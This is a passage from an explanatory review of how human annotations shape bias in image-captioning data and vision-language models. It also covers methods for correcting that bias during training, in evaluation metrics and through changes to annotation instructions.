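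However, a model can avoid these errors by writing "person", since the researchers counted neutral captions as correct. In a second test, which allowed no neutral answer, the models saw a picture of someone at work and had to complete a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men when the picture showed one person. Phi-3.5's was 13 points higher for men. The two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, had gaps of less than five points. A model can therefore have stereotypes that seldom appear in its captions, though the newest models tested showed little sign of this.

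The study mainly examined how the models' errors changed when the prompt included examples, each a picture with its caption, to show them what to do. When all the examples showed men, the models made more errors on pictures of women, while their errors on men stayed about the same. Examples of women had the reverse effect. The shifts were small in captions, where not every model followed the pattern, but could be very large in the pronoun test. With eight examples of women, MiniCPM-o's error rate went from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men.

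The choice of people in the examples changes the output even when the annotators are unbiased and every caption is accurate. Choosing the examples that most resembled the new picture didn't help, because the pool contained 538 images of men and 267 of women, so the selected examples also skewed towards men.

### Models that learn from web text

Many vision-language models learn mostly from text that no paid annotator wrote. LAION-400M contains 400 million images from the web, each with its alt text, the text a website attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. The people who wrote it were selling products, reporting news or labelling their own pictures, and had no annotation instructions, so they may describe images differently from crowdworkers.

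*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used software to find the people in the dataset's images and label their perceived gender and race or ethnicity. It labelled about 200 million people, of whom 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with most of the rest unclear. The race labels are uncertain, but people also disagree about them. In a check of 648 images, the software agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.64 and 0.65).

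The audit then searched the alt text for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the images would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as white appeared with them 22% less often. These numbers again combine the two sources. A news site may publish more photographs of men in reports on crime, or writers may choose harsher words for some groups, and word counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

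To study how such patterns reach models, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for types of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of matching images that showed women. They compared this with how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women rather than men. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures they used. It was 0.80 for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on similar data.

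The audit states that, in these results, the data predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. These percentages are squared correlations, so they measure how much of the variation between words a straight line can explain. They don't measure how much the models amplify the skew in their data. If a model exactly doubled every skew, the line would fit perfectly and the figure would be 100%.

The correlation also does not prove that LAION caused the bias, since "sailor" probably goes with pictures of men in any large collection. The researchers note that testing how training choices affect the transfer of bias would require training CLIP from scratch. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not perceived as white.

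### When models write the captions

Developers increasingly train models on captions that other models generated. This removes the crowdworker, but the captioning model has learned from human text and can make mistakes that people rarely make.

Some distortions decrease when a model writes the descriptions. The LAION researchers had InternVL3-8B describe each of the 200 million people, and found few words related to crime and a positive tone overall. But the improvement is relative to web text, which is probably a lower standard than COCO's descriptions. Describing everyone in the same polite tone may also hide differences in what the model associates with them.

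Models also introduce a new distortion by mentioning people who aren't there. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) gave people and 22 open models the same instruction to write a one-sentence best guess of what might be happening in a scene. For 664 images without people, a person appeared in 48.8% of the models' captions and 12.5% of the human ones. When someone was visible, models and humans mentioned people about equally often.

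The models did this mostly with pictures of things people use, such as tableware and tools, and much less with animals or plants. Madinei and colleagues think the models usually infer a human activity from the objects, rather than mistakenly detecting a person who isn't there. Van Miltenburg found the same kind of unwarranted inference in Flickr30K. The human writers also made this inference, but only a quarter as often as the models.

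The instruction invited guesses, so neither rate applies to ordinary captions. The models' rate also depends on the choice of images. With the same instruction, they mentioned a person for only 13.1% of another set of 400 photographs without people, which had no human captions for comparison.

People don't seem to want these additions. When human judges compared a Qwen3-VL-8B caption with a human one of similar length, their odds of choosing the model's caption were about a third as high if only that caption mentioned a person. The preference against such captions was even stronger when the researchers used the models as judges, so the models could detect the problem in a finished caption.

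The result also helps to explain an earlier finding. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested how much descriptions changed when the researchers removed one object from a picture. Compared with human descriptions, the models' descriptions depended more on the object's size and less on whether it was a person. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were inventing absent people or overlooking visible ones, but the newer counts suggest they were inventing them.

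Automatically choosing the best machine-written captions could introduce another bias. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested five programs that score how well a caption fits an image. The scores changed when the researchers added cultural or economic adjectives, for example by calling the same bed "African" or "American". A developer who kept only high-scoring captions might therefore favour some unsupported adjectives over others.

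### Changing only the descriptions

To show that descriptions cause a model's bias, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same photographs and vary only the descriptions. Ye and colleagues did this with captions in seven languages. Their models learned what speakers of each language tend to mention, but the researchers didn't test for stereotypes.

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether models repeat annotators' stereotypes. They trained BLIP separately on four sets of captions for COCO's training images, then examined the captions it produced for new images. Annotators wrote one set, and software produced three more detailed sets. For ShareGPT4V, the vision-language model GPT-4V wrote the captions. For FuseCap and CapsFusion, ChatGPT combined the original captions with the output of other vision models.

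| Captions used for training | Average length (tokens) | Wrong gender, trained model | Difference between men and women in objects named: training captions, then model | Captions naming an absent object: training captions, then model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO annotators | 11 | 3.1% | 7.0, then 7.8 | 0%, then 4.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 3.4% | 24.9, then 30.5 | 20.7%, then 21.5% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 4.8% | 9.9, then 16.3 | 9.2%, then 13.2% |
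| CapsFusion | 17 | 4.2% | 7.6, then 8.8 | 3.5%, then 7.2% |

To measure uneven mention, shown in the fourth column, Hirota and colleagues calculated how often captions named each kind of object when it was in a picture of a man and when it was in a picture of a woman, then averaged the differences in percentage points. Annotators mentioned handbags about equally often for both, but the ShareGPT4V captions named them much more often for men, which resembles the human habit of pointing out the unexpected.

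Since the photographs and the starting model were the same, the differences between the trained models must come mainly from the captions. This is good evidence that captions can change how biased a model is, but much weaker evidence that machines write worse captions than people. The annotators' error rate is 0% by construction, because the researchers used their captions as part of the standard for what was in each picture. If an annotator had guessed someone's gender wrongly, a machine caption with the right gender would count as an error.

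A 166-token caption also has many more chances than an 11-token one to name an object that isn't in the image. At least one absent object was mentioned in 20.7% of ShareGPT4V's captions, while 5.7% of all the objects mentioned were absent. Some of the objects counted as absent may have been present, since COCO's labels miss many small things.

The experiment also could not isolate the effect of the annotators' stereotypes, because the four sets differ in length, detail and author. Bhargava made a narrower change, replacing all gendered words in COCO's captions with neutral ones, but this removed correct genders as well as guesses.

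A direct test would correct only the statements that the pictures don't support. Researchers would write "person" for the blurry motorcyclist whom three annotators called a man, and keep "man" wherever the picture justified it. They would train one copy of a model on the original descriptions and another on the corrected ones, then have both describe new pictures of motorcyclists whose gender can't be seen. If only the first copy wrote "man", the annotators' guesses would be the cause. If both did, they would have learned to do so from the many photographs in which the motorcyclist really is a man.

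## Can training correct for flawed annotations?

Correcting every description by hand would be expensive, so researchers have tried to train better models on the flawed descriptions. Some methods deal with omissions by separating what a picture contains from what annotators choose to mention. Others try to stop models from guessing a person's gender.

### Separating presence from mention

An ordinary classifier trained on descriptions learns to ignore bicycles in the background, just as annotators do. To avoid this, Misra and colleagues split the prediction in two for each of the 1,000 most common words in COCO's descriptions. A presence classifier, *v*, estimates the probability that the thing is in the image. A relevance classifier, *r*, estimates the probability that annotators mention it, given whether it is there. Let *I* be the image, let *z* be 1 if the thing is present and 0 if not,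 and let *y* be 1 if anyone mentions it and 0 if not. The two classifiers combine into a prediction of what annotators will do:

h(y | I) = r(y | z = 1, I) × v(z = 1 | I) + r(y | z = 0, I) × v(z = 0 | I)

Training works as follows:

1. A neural network divides the image into a 12 × 12 grid and calculates a set of features for each region.
2. For *v*, the network estimates the probability that each region shows the thing. It multiplies together the probabilities that each region does not show it and subtracts the result from 1, so one clear region is enough.
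3. For *r*, the network averages the features of all 144 regions to summarise the whole scene. It uses the summary to estimate how likely annotators are to mention the thing if it is present and if it is absent.
4. The network compares only *h* with the annotators' labels, then adjusts both *v* and *r* to make *h* more accurate.

Misra and colleagues train the network for four passes through the training images. For the first two, they fix *r* as if annotators mentioned everything present and nothing absent. They let *r* change in the last two.

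Suppose *v* gives a probability of 0.9 that a picture contains a bicycle leaning against a wall. Suppose *r* gives a probability of 0.3 that an annotator mentions the bicycle if it is there and 0.01 if it isn't. Then *h* is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.271.

If nobody mentions the bicycle, the split model's training penalty (the log loss) is −ln(1 − 0.271), or 0.32. An ordinary classifier that gave the bicycle a probability of 0.9 would receive a penalty of −ln(0.1), or 2.30. Its penalty would also change about 25 times as fast with its estimate, so training would push that estimate down more strongly. The split model can therefore keep detecting bicycles that nobody mentions.

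A missing mention is still evidence that an object is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on *r*. In this example, it lowers the probability that a bicycle is present only from 0.90 to 0.86. For an elephant, which annotators might mention in 95% of the images that contain one, it would lower the same starting probability to 0.31.

#### How well it worked

To test *v*, Misra and colleagues used COCO's separate object labels, which they had not used to train it. They ranked the test images by the estimated probability that each contained a given object and measured how consistently the images containing it ranked above the others. This measure, mean average precision, is 100 for a perfect ranking. Over 73 kinds of object, an ordinary classifier trained on the descriptions scored 63.7 and *v* scored 66.8. A classifier trained on the object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed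 about a quarter of the gap.

However, *h* scored 66.5 on the same test even though it predicts mentions. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the two parts together, and using *v* instead of *h* added only 0.3 points. Misra and colleagues say the difference is small because annotators usually mention large objects of these 73 kinds.

They also tested how well *h* predicted which of the 1,000 words annotators would use:

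| Model | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 34.0 |
| Ordinary classifier with as many parameters as the split model | 33.8 |
| Split model in which *r* ignores the image | 34.3 |
| Full split model | 36.3 |

The second row shows that the improvement did not come from making the model larger. The third row supports the claim that omissions depend on the particular picture, since the model improved little when it had to use the same mention rate for every picture of a bicycle.

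The largest gain was on photographs that Flickr users had tagged themselves, where the score rose from 5.7 to 11.2. But Misra and colleagues scored this test against the users' tags, so the gain shows that the model predicted tags better, not that it recognised more of what was in the photographs.

These networks are about a decade old. *Incomplete Multi-Label Image Recognition by Co-learning Semantic-Aware Features and Label Recovery* (2025) presents a more recent method, which replaces missing labels with the model's own predictions. However, the method needs to know which labels are missing, and a description doesn't provide this information. An annotator who doesn't mention a bicycle may have seen one and ignored it, or may not have seen one at all.

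#### Why the labels can't settle the split

The labels show only how often annotators mention an object. If they never mention absent objects, the probability of a mention is *v* × *r*, where *v* is the probability that the object is present and *r* is the probability that annotators mention it when it is. A value of 0.27 could mean that a bicycle is probably present but seldom mentioned when it is (0.9 × 0.3), or that it is probably absent but usually mentioned when present (0.3 × 0.9). Both explanations fit the labels equally well, and more labels of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

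Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) describes finding both quantities as "clearly impossible in general". Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, note that a model can fit the data perfectly by assuming people label everything present. For image descriptions, that assumption would make *v* an ordinary predictor of mentions again.

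Extra assumptions can solve the problem. Bekker and Davis assume that only certain known features affect whether people label something, and that for every combination of those features, some examples are certain to be positive. For bicycles, there would have to be some unmistakable ones in the background as well as in the foreground, and the share of these that annotators mention would give *r*. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that the split is also determined if both probabilities follow logistic curves with different parameters, but annotators' behaviour may not follow such a curve.

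Misra and colleagues make no assumption that guarantees the right split. They rely on the design of the network, in which *v* detects the thing in individual regions and *r* uses the whole scene, and on the first two passes, which train *v* to predict mentions. Without that start, the network could reverse the meanings of "present" and "absent" and fit the labels just as well. The results suggest that these choices work for common objects, but the researchers could confirm this only because COCO has separate object labels.

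They did not test social inferences. The 1,000 words include "man" and "woman", but the test of presence counted both as "person", so a wrong guess about gender was not counted as an error. In principle, *r* could learn that annotators write "man" for motorcyclists whose gender can't be seen. But if annotators nearly always do this, the labels look the same as they would if all of these motorcyclists were visibly men.

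### Equalizer: making the model look at the person

In 2018, Burns and colleagues introduced Equalizer, a way of training captioning models to judge gender from the person rather than the surroundings. It adds two penalties to the usual penalty for predicting the wrong word.

The Appearance Confusion Loss uses copies of the training images in which a flat colour covers the people. Since these copies contain no proper evidence of gender, the model should assign equal probabilities to "man" and "woman". The penalty is the difference between the two probabilities. If the model assigns 0.6 to "man" and 0.1 to "woman" for a covered snowboarder, the penalty is 0.5.

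The Confident Loss applies to the original image. If the annotator wrote "woman", the penalty is the probability the model assigns to "man" divided by the probability it assigns to "woman". If the model assigns 0.2 to "man", 0.5 to "woman" and 0.3 to "person", the penalty is 0.4. The penalty is also 0.4 if the model assigns 0.02 to "man", 0.05 to "woman" and 0.93 to "person", so the loss does not discourage neutral words.

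Burns and colleagues tested Equalizer on COCO images whose gender labels they took from the descriptions. They compared it with the same captioning model trained on the same images without the two penalties. The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0% on a test set with about three times as many men as women, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on a set with 500 of each. On the first set, the results differed greatly by gender:

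| | Correct gender | Wrong gender | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary training | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men, ordinary training | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Equalizer made far fewer mistakes about women, but it also stopped giving the gender of many men whom the ordinary model had described correctly. Whether this is a loss depends on how many of those men were identifiable, and labels taken from descriptions can't show that.

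Most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss, which alone reduced the error rates on the two sets to 7.6% and 10.1%. The Appearance Confusion Loss alone reduced them only to 12.4% and 17.4%. The Confident Loss treats the annotators' words as correct, so if an annotator called a blurry motorcyclist a man, it trains the model to prefer "man" to "woman" for that picture. Equalizer is therefore better suited to correcting a model's reliance on context than to correcting the annotators' guesses.

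Equalizer made a captioning model better at recognising women and men, but the model also used more stereotyped words for them. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, removed gendered words from the model's captions and from annotators' descriptions, then measured how much better a program could guess a person's gender from the captions than from the descriptions. In their test, Equalizer reduced gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but widened this gap from 7.2 to 11.8 points.

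In a later paper, *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, the same researchers (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) show a picture that the original model described as "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water". Equalizer corrected the gender but changed the elephant to a dog, producing the caption "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

Equalizer also needs an outline of every person in the training images. COCO provides these, but other datasets would need software to find the people.

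### Captioning without gender, then adding it back

Bhargava avoided this side effect by removing gender from the captioning model. In the training descriptions, "man" and "woman" became "person", "boy" and "girl" became "youngster", and "his" and "her" became "its". A model trained on these sentences can't learn that a man is more likely than a woman to be wearing a suit, because it never learns to distinguish men from women.

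A second model then classifies the person as male, female or indeterminate, using only the part of the image that contains them. Simple rules put this label back into the caption. If the caption mentions one person, the second model classifies the largest person in the image. If it mentions a group, the model classifies up to six people, and the rules use "men" or "women" only if all of them receive the same label.

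Bhargava tested the second model on about 1,040 COCO images of one person, using the annotators' words as the standard. An image counted as indeterminate if at least four of the five annotators had used a neutral word. The comparison was with the gender in the captions of an ordinary 2018 model:

| | Ordinary captioning model | Person-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Women | 66.3% | 83.3% |
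| Indeterminate | 44.1% | 47.3% |
| Overall | 69.6% | 80.1% |

The overall gain is probably closer to five points than ten. The ordinary model wrote 65 captions that mentioned no person. The overall figure appears to count these as errors, but the figures for each group leave them out. Without these captions, the model's overall accuracy would be about 75%.

The improvement for women is large either way. But the classifier still assigned a gender to more than half of the people whose gender annotators had mostly avoided stating. It was trained on only 2,819 images labelled indeterminate, compared with 14,620 of men and 7,243 of women. The annotators may also have all guessed the person's gender in some of the images labelled as men or women. Cropping the image removes much of the context that led to those guesses, but it doesn't correct the labels.

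The method also has practical limitations. Bhargava used COCO's bounding boxes to locate people, so a real system would need a person detector and would inherit its mistakes. The rules also can't identify which person is doing what. If a caption describes one person holding an umbrella and another standing nearby, the rules can't determine which of them is the woman.

### BioPro: removing gender inside a trained model

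Both of these methods require training a captioning model, which takes a lot of computation for large vision-language models. The method in *BioPro* instead changes an already trained model's internal representation of a picture, the long list of numbers from which it generates the caption.

To find the part of the representation that carries gender, the researchers used 5,000 pairs of computer-generated images that differ mainly in whether the person is a man or a woman. They subtracted one representation from the other in each pair and found the few directions in which the pairs differed most. If the columns of a matrix *U* contain these directions, the method replaces a representation *H* with

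H′ = (I − UUᵀ)H

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes everything that lies along the gender directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

Making this change to every picture would also remove gender when it is visible, so the method first measures how strongly the representation points along the main gender direction and makes the change only if that value is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using half of the COCO images for which Zhao and colleagues had collected direct gender labels, and tested the method on the other half.

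They used two open models from 2023 and 2024 and counted how many captions contained a gendered word. Ideally, this number would fall for pictures where annotators were unsure of the person's gender and stay the same where the gender was clear.

| | LLaVA-1.5, unsure | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unsure | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 36.2% | 80.3% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
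| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 64.1% |
| BioPro without the threshold | 20.3% | 61.9% | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| First instruction not to guess | 21.8% | 61.8% | 8.3% | 48.9% |
| Second instruction not to guess | 16.3% | 54.9% | 7.1% | 38.7% |

BioPro reduced guessing while keeping more of the justified gender words than either instruction did. But pictures where gender is clear outnumber unclear ones by about three to one. On the test half, LLaVA-1.5 with BioPro stopped using gendered words for about 225 unclear pictures and about 620 clear ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, the numbers were about 60 and 460.

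This may still be worthwhile, since calling a clearly visible woman "a person" is accurate and avoids a guess that might be false. The researchers also counted gendered words without checking them, so some of those lost from descriptions of clear pictures may have been wrong. For LLaVA-NeXT, however, the benefit is small. Telling the model not to guess removes more guesses and requires no access to its internal workings, though it also removes many more justified gender words.

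*BioPro* also tested LIBRA, a program that rewrites a model's finished captions (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023). It was trained to turn artificially stereotyped captions back into the annotators' original descriptions. On the unsure pictures, LIBRA increased the share of captions with a gendered word from 36.2% to 64.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.9% to 69.0% for LLaVA-NeXT. LIBRA was designed to correct stereotypes rather than to avoid stating a gender, but the result shows the risk of using annotators' descriptions as examples of unbiased captions.

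### When the test contains the same mistakes

Annotators' descriptions are also used to score captions, so a corrected model will lose points when it correctly writes "person" where all five annotators guessed "man."

This may have happened to Equalizer. Its score on METEOR, which measures how well a caption's words match the annotators', fell from 25.2 to 24.3. Burns and colleagues suggest that the model lost points for using neutral words where annotators had used gendered ones. The score can't show whether those neutral words were sensible or too cautious.

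Burns and colleagues also used the number of annotators who mentioned gender to judge how visible it was. When they treated a picture as gendered only if at least three of the five annotators had mentioned gender, Equalizer was the most accurate model they compared. When one mention was enough, Equalizer did worse than some others, and the most accurate model was one that almost always stated a gender. The ranking therefore depended on how many mentions they required.

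Bhargava's two-part system shows a similar reversal. On COCO's full test set, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on CIDEr, another measure of similarity to the annotators' descriptions (0.893 against 0.902). Bhargava then collected 182 test images that went against the patterns in the training data, such as women snowboarding and men knitting. On these, the two-part system scored higher for both women (0.842 against 0.768) and men (0.827 against 0.705). A model that relies on stereotypes can do well on an ordinary test set because most of the pictures in the set fit those stereotypes.

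In the study by Misra and colleagues, even two outputs of the same model ranked differently depending on what they were scored against. *h* beat *v* by 36.3 to 35.1 when scored against the descriptions, but *v* scored slightly higher against the object labels.

A single word can greatly change these scores. In an example from the 2023 paper by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption about a man in front of a white truck. All five annotators had written "standing", and the caption's BLEU-4 score fell from 79.6 to 47.5. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words. The researchers consider both words valid and note that annotators use "posing" more often for women. But "standing" was hardly a stereotype, and "posing" adds a guess about what the man was doing. The example is better evidence that the score is sensitive to wording than that LIBRA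 improved the caption.

One alternative is CLIPScore, which scores captions with a CLIP model and needs no human descriptions. It gave the "posing" caption a slightly higher score than the original. But CLIP has biases of its own. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions that differed only in gender, such as "a man who is cooking" and "a woman who is cooking". For 55% of the professions, activities and objects they examined, its accuracy in choosing the right caption differed significantly between men and women.

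CLIPScore also gave the same average score to the captions of a biased model and a debiased one. When Qiu and colleagues used it as a reward in training, the captioning model's gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore removed the measured bias, but the reference sentences in that test always gave the correct gender. With COCO's descriptions as references, the combined score would still reward captions that match an annotator's guess.

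The most direct solution is to correct the test set. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) uses vision-language models to find missing labels. In one image labelled only "forest", the models also identified a man and a boy. This method works best for plainly visible things. When a person's gender can't be seen, a model trained on human descriptions may make the same guess as the annotators, so people need to check those images and be able to answer "unsure".

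## Which changes to the annotation task help?

Researchers can also try to keep distortions out of the data by changing what they ask annotators to do. The evidence that this works is strongest for omissions, because one experiment collected captions for the same photographs under different instructions.

### Asking for what annotators leave out

Kamath and colleagues picked 100 COCO images at random and collected four sets of 100 captions for them through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. One set followed COCO's original instructions. Two others followed instructions adapted from LLaVA-1.5's training data and from PixMo, the part of Molmo's data in which people described images aloud. Both included requests for the number of objects and their positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the instructions for the fourth set themselves and asked for everything they had expected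 people to omit: position, number, absence and time.

Captions had to contain at least eight words, and annotators could write as much as they needed. Kamath and colleagues then read the captions and counted how many really contained each kind of information:

| Information in the caption | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
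| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Absence | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

Annotators mentioned absence and time far more often when asked to, and the increase from 2 captions in 100 to 52 or 44 is too large to be due to chance. Under the new instructions, 14% of captions mentioned position, which is more than in COCO and less than in PixMo, but with only 100 captions per set, either difference could easily be due to chance.

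Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking annotators for one kind of information does not lead them to include others. The clearest case is time, which annotators almost never mentioned under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions. This fits Grice's maxims, since annotators asked for the number of chairs can infer that the reader cares about numbers, but not that the reader cares about what happened earlier. The evidence on absence is more mixed. PixMo's instructions did not ask for it, yet 12 captions mentioned something absent, compared with 2 under COCO's instructions. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

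The results for time also help to explain why COCO's captions rarely mention it. COCO's instructions told annotators not to describe past or future events, but annotators wrote about time just as rarely under the two sets of instructions without that ban. Lifting the ban would therefore not be enough to make annotators write about time more often.

#### Would longer captions do the same?

Kamath and colleagues also collected 50 captions under COCO's instructions, but raised the minimum length from eight words to 50. Ten captions (20%) gave a position and 25 (50%) gave a number, about twice the rates for the shorter captions. None mentioned absence or time. With so few captions, the true rates for absence and time could be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the rates when annotators were asked directly for this information.

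Length did help with position and number. The longer captions did about as well on both as those written under PixMo's explicit request. So people who have to keep writing seem to add more of what they already tend to mention, but not things they normally leave out altogether.

#### Would the new captions improve a model?

Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they used existing data to imitate one. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on a mixture in which 39% of the examples involved counting, the same share as in their captions. The mixture contained 9,000 examples from TallyQA, a dataset of questions about how many things are in a picture, and 17,138 from LLaVA-1.5's own data. It improved the model's counting somewhat more than LLaVA-1.5's data alone did.

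This result shows that the model can learn from more examples of counting, but it is weak evidence that the captions would help. The TallyQA examples were direct questions with answers, and Kamath and colleagues chose 1,000 for each number from two to ten. Most of the numbers in the captions that people wrote were "two", so captions with the same mix of numbers would give a model far fewer examples of seven or eight. The researchers also did not train a model on examples of absence or time, where the new instructions had made the most difference.

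### Can instructions also reduce guesses?

Instructions that reduce omissions could increase guessing. For example, annotators who have to write what happened before a photograph was taken will often have to make it up. Kamath and colleagues counted only the statements that the image supported, not any unsupported ones that annotators may have written.

There seems to be no comparable trial of whether instructions reduce stereotyped guesses about people, and the existing datasets provide only weak evidence. Flickr30K's annotators guessed even though their instructions told them not to make unfounded assumptions, while COCO's annotators rarely broke the ban on describing past or future events. Annotators may follow a specific ban more reliably than a general one because they don't have to decide which of their assumptions are unfounded. But COCO's ban was also easy to follow because people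 seldom write about past or future events anyway.

To write specific bans, researchers need to know which guesses to expect. In *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, Hu and Strout (2018) paid crowdworkers five cents to suggest three stereotypes that a research team might overlook when building an image dataset, giving "A woman cooking" as a basic example. Many of the 174 people who answered wrote only a word or two. Hu and Strout then clarified that they wanted situations a photograph could show, and asked people to explain each suggestion. The share of answers shorter than three words fell from 16% to 5.4%.

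The comparison is not quite fair, because the second percentage appears to include both explanations and suggestions. But even if every short answer had been a suggestion, the share would have been only 11%. The clearer task also took people twice as long, about six minutes on average, so they earned less than 50 cents an hour.

The two questionnaires together cost about $16 before fees, making this one of the cheapest precautions available. Hu and Strout studied what people suggested but did not test whether annotators who receive a list of stereotypes make fewer guesses. A list might even make annotators think of the stereotypes.

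#### Showing annotators what others wrote

The closest thing to a trial on stereotypes is a Mechanical Turk experiment that changed what annotators saw rather than their instructions. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) had crowdworkers describe images of people. Their descriptions showed signs of linguistic bias, which became stronger when the page displayed the image's "popular tags", which websites often use to show people what others have written.

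This is a reason to have annotators work independently. It costs nothing and makes agreement between annotators more informative, since they can't copy each other. But working alone does not remove a stereotype that each annotator already has. The five annotators of one Flickr30K image also wrote their captions separately, and two of them still described the man as the woman's boss.

#### What a trial would need

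Researchers could test whether instructions reduce guesses in the same way that Kamath and colleagues tested whether they reduce omissions. The researchers would choose photographs that invite guesses, such as a man and a woman talking in an office or a motorcyclist in a helmet. Some annotators would receive ordinary instructions, others a general warning against assumptions, and others specific rules such as "write 'person' if you can't see the person's gender". Judges who didn't know which instructions each annotator had received would count the unwarranted inferences.

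Such a trial would need more captions than the experiment on omissions. Suppose 10% of captions contain a particular kind of guess and better instructions cut this to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 captions per set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to check whether annotators stopped mentioning things the picture does show, as the two models tested in *BioPro* did when instructed not to guess.

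### Letting annotators answer "unknown"

An annotator who can choose only "man" or "woman" has to guess when a picture shows neither clearly. Schumann and colleagues addressed this when they relabelled 100,000 Open Images photographs to create More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP).

The original procedure had also missed many people, because annotators usually drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed labels. In one wedding photograph, they boxed the bride but not the groom. Schumann and colleagues therefore separated finding people from describing them:

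1. They randomly selected photographs in which annotators had already confirmed at least one of the labels "person", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl".
2. Annotators drew a box around every person, whatever the person's age or gender.
3. For each box, they chose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown" for perceived gender presentation.
4. They chose "young", "middle", "older" or "unknown" for perceived age.

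In their guidelines, Schumann and colleagues explained that no single feature settles how someone presents their gender, so a person with short hair can still look predominantly feminine. They also showed annotators example pictures chosen to contradict common stereotypes. Annotators could choose a gender even if the face was hidden, but had to answer "unknown" if the picture didn't contain enough information. There was no "non-binary" option, because the researchers considered it impossible to see someone's gender identity in a photograph.

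| | Original labels | MIAP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a box | 357,870 | 454,331 | +27% |
| Feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | +32% |
| Masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | +21% |
| No gender given, or "unknown" | 138,267 | 179,612 | +30% |

Annotators found at least one missing person in 30,474 of the 100,000 photographs. The largest percentage increase was for people who look feminine, so the original procedure had missed them more often. Schumann and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people use "girl" for women of any age but "boy" mostly for children. If one annotator confirmed "girl" for a photograph and the next thought some of the women in it were too old to be called girls, those women got no box.

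It isn't clear from the numbers that the "unknown" option reduced guessing. The share of boxes without a gender label was 39% before MIAP and 40% after. It rose from 34% to 38% in the training photographs but fell from 62% to 45% in the validation and test photographs. In the validation and test photographs, the original annotators had also drawn boxes for the general label "person", which carries no gender. MIAP's annotators were asked directly about each person's gender, and the number of gender labels in those photographs more than doubled.

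Researchers could measure the effect on guessing by tracking individual people in the images and counting how many tiny figures changed from "man" to "unknown". They could also repeat the test in which Wang and colleagues found that 69% of unidentifiable people in Open Images had male labels. Wang and colleagues advised researchers to be careful with those labels so that models don't learn from them.

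MIAP's design also prevents marking, at least for the two traits it covers, because annotators answer the same questions about everyone. However, this means annotators have to judge the gender of many people for whom a caption writer could have left it out. To limit the possible harm, Schumann and colleagues changed the gender label of everyone labelled "young" to "unknown" in the published data, and they oppose using the labels to train software that classifies people by gender. They say they covered only these five labels because of the amount of manual work involved. The 100,000 photographs are about 1% of Open Images.

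### Removing labels that a picture can't support

Annotators have to guess at some labels in almost any picture. The full version of ImageNet took its vocabulary from the WordNet database, including 2,832 categories of people such as "philanthropist" and "job candidate". In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tried to identify the categories that should not be in the dataset.

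They give several reasons why annotators had accepted pictures for such categories. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A photograph usually can't show that someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word will find people in traditional Bahamian costume, and annotators will reasonably confirm them. A model trained on these pictures then learns to associate Bahamians with such costumes.

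Yang and colleagues filtered the categories in two stages. First, 12 graduate students marked as unsafe any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend if applied wrongly, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The students were told to mark a category as unsafe if in doubt. They marked 1,593 categories as unsafe and left 1,239.

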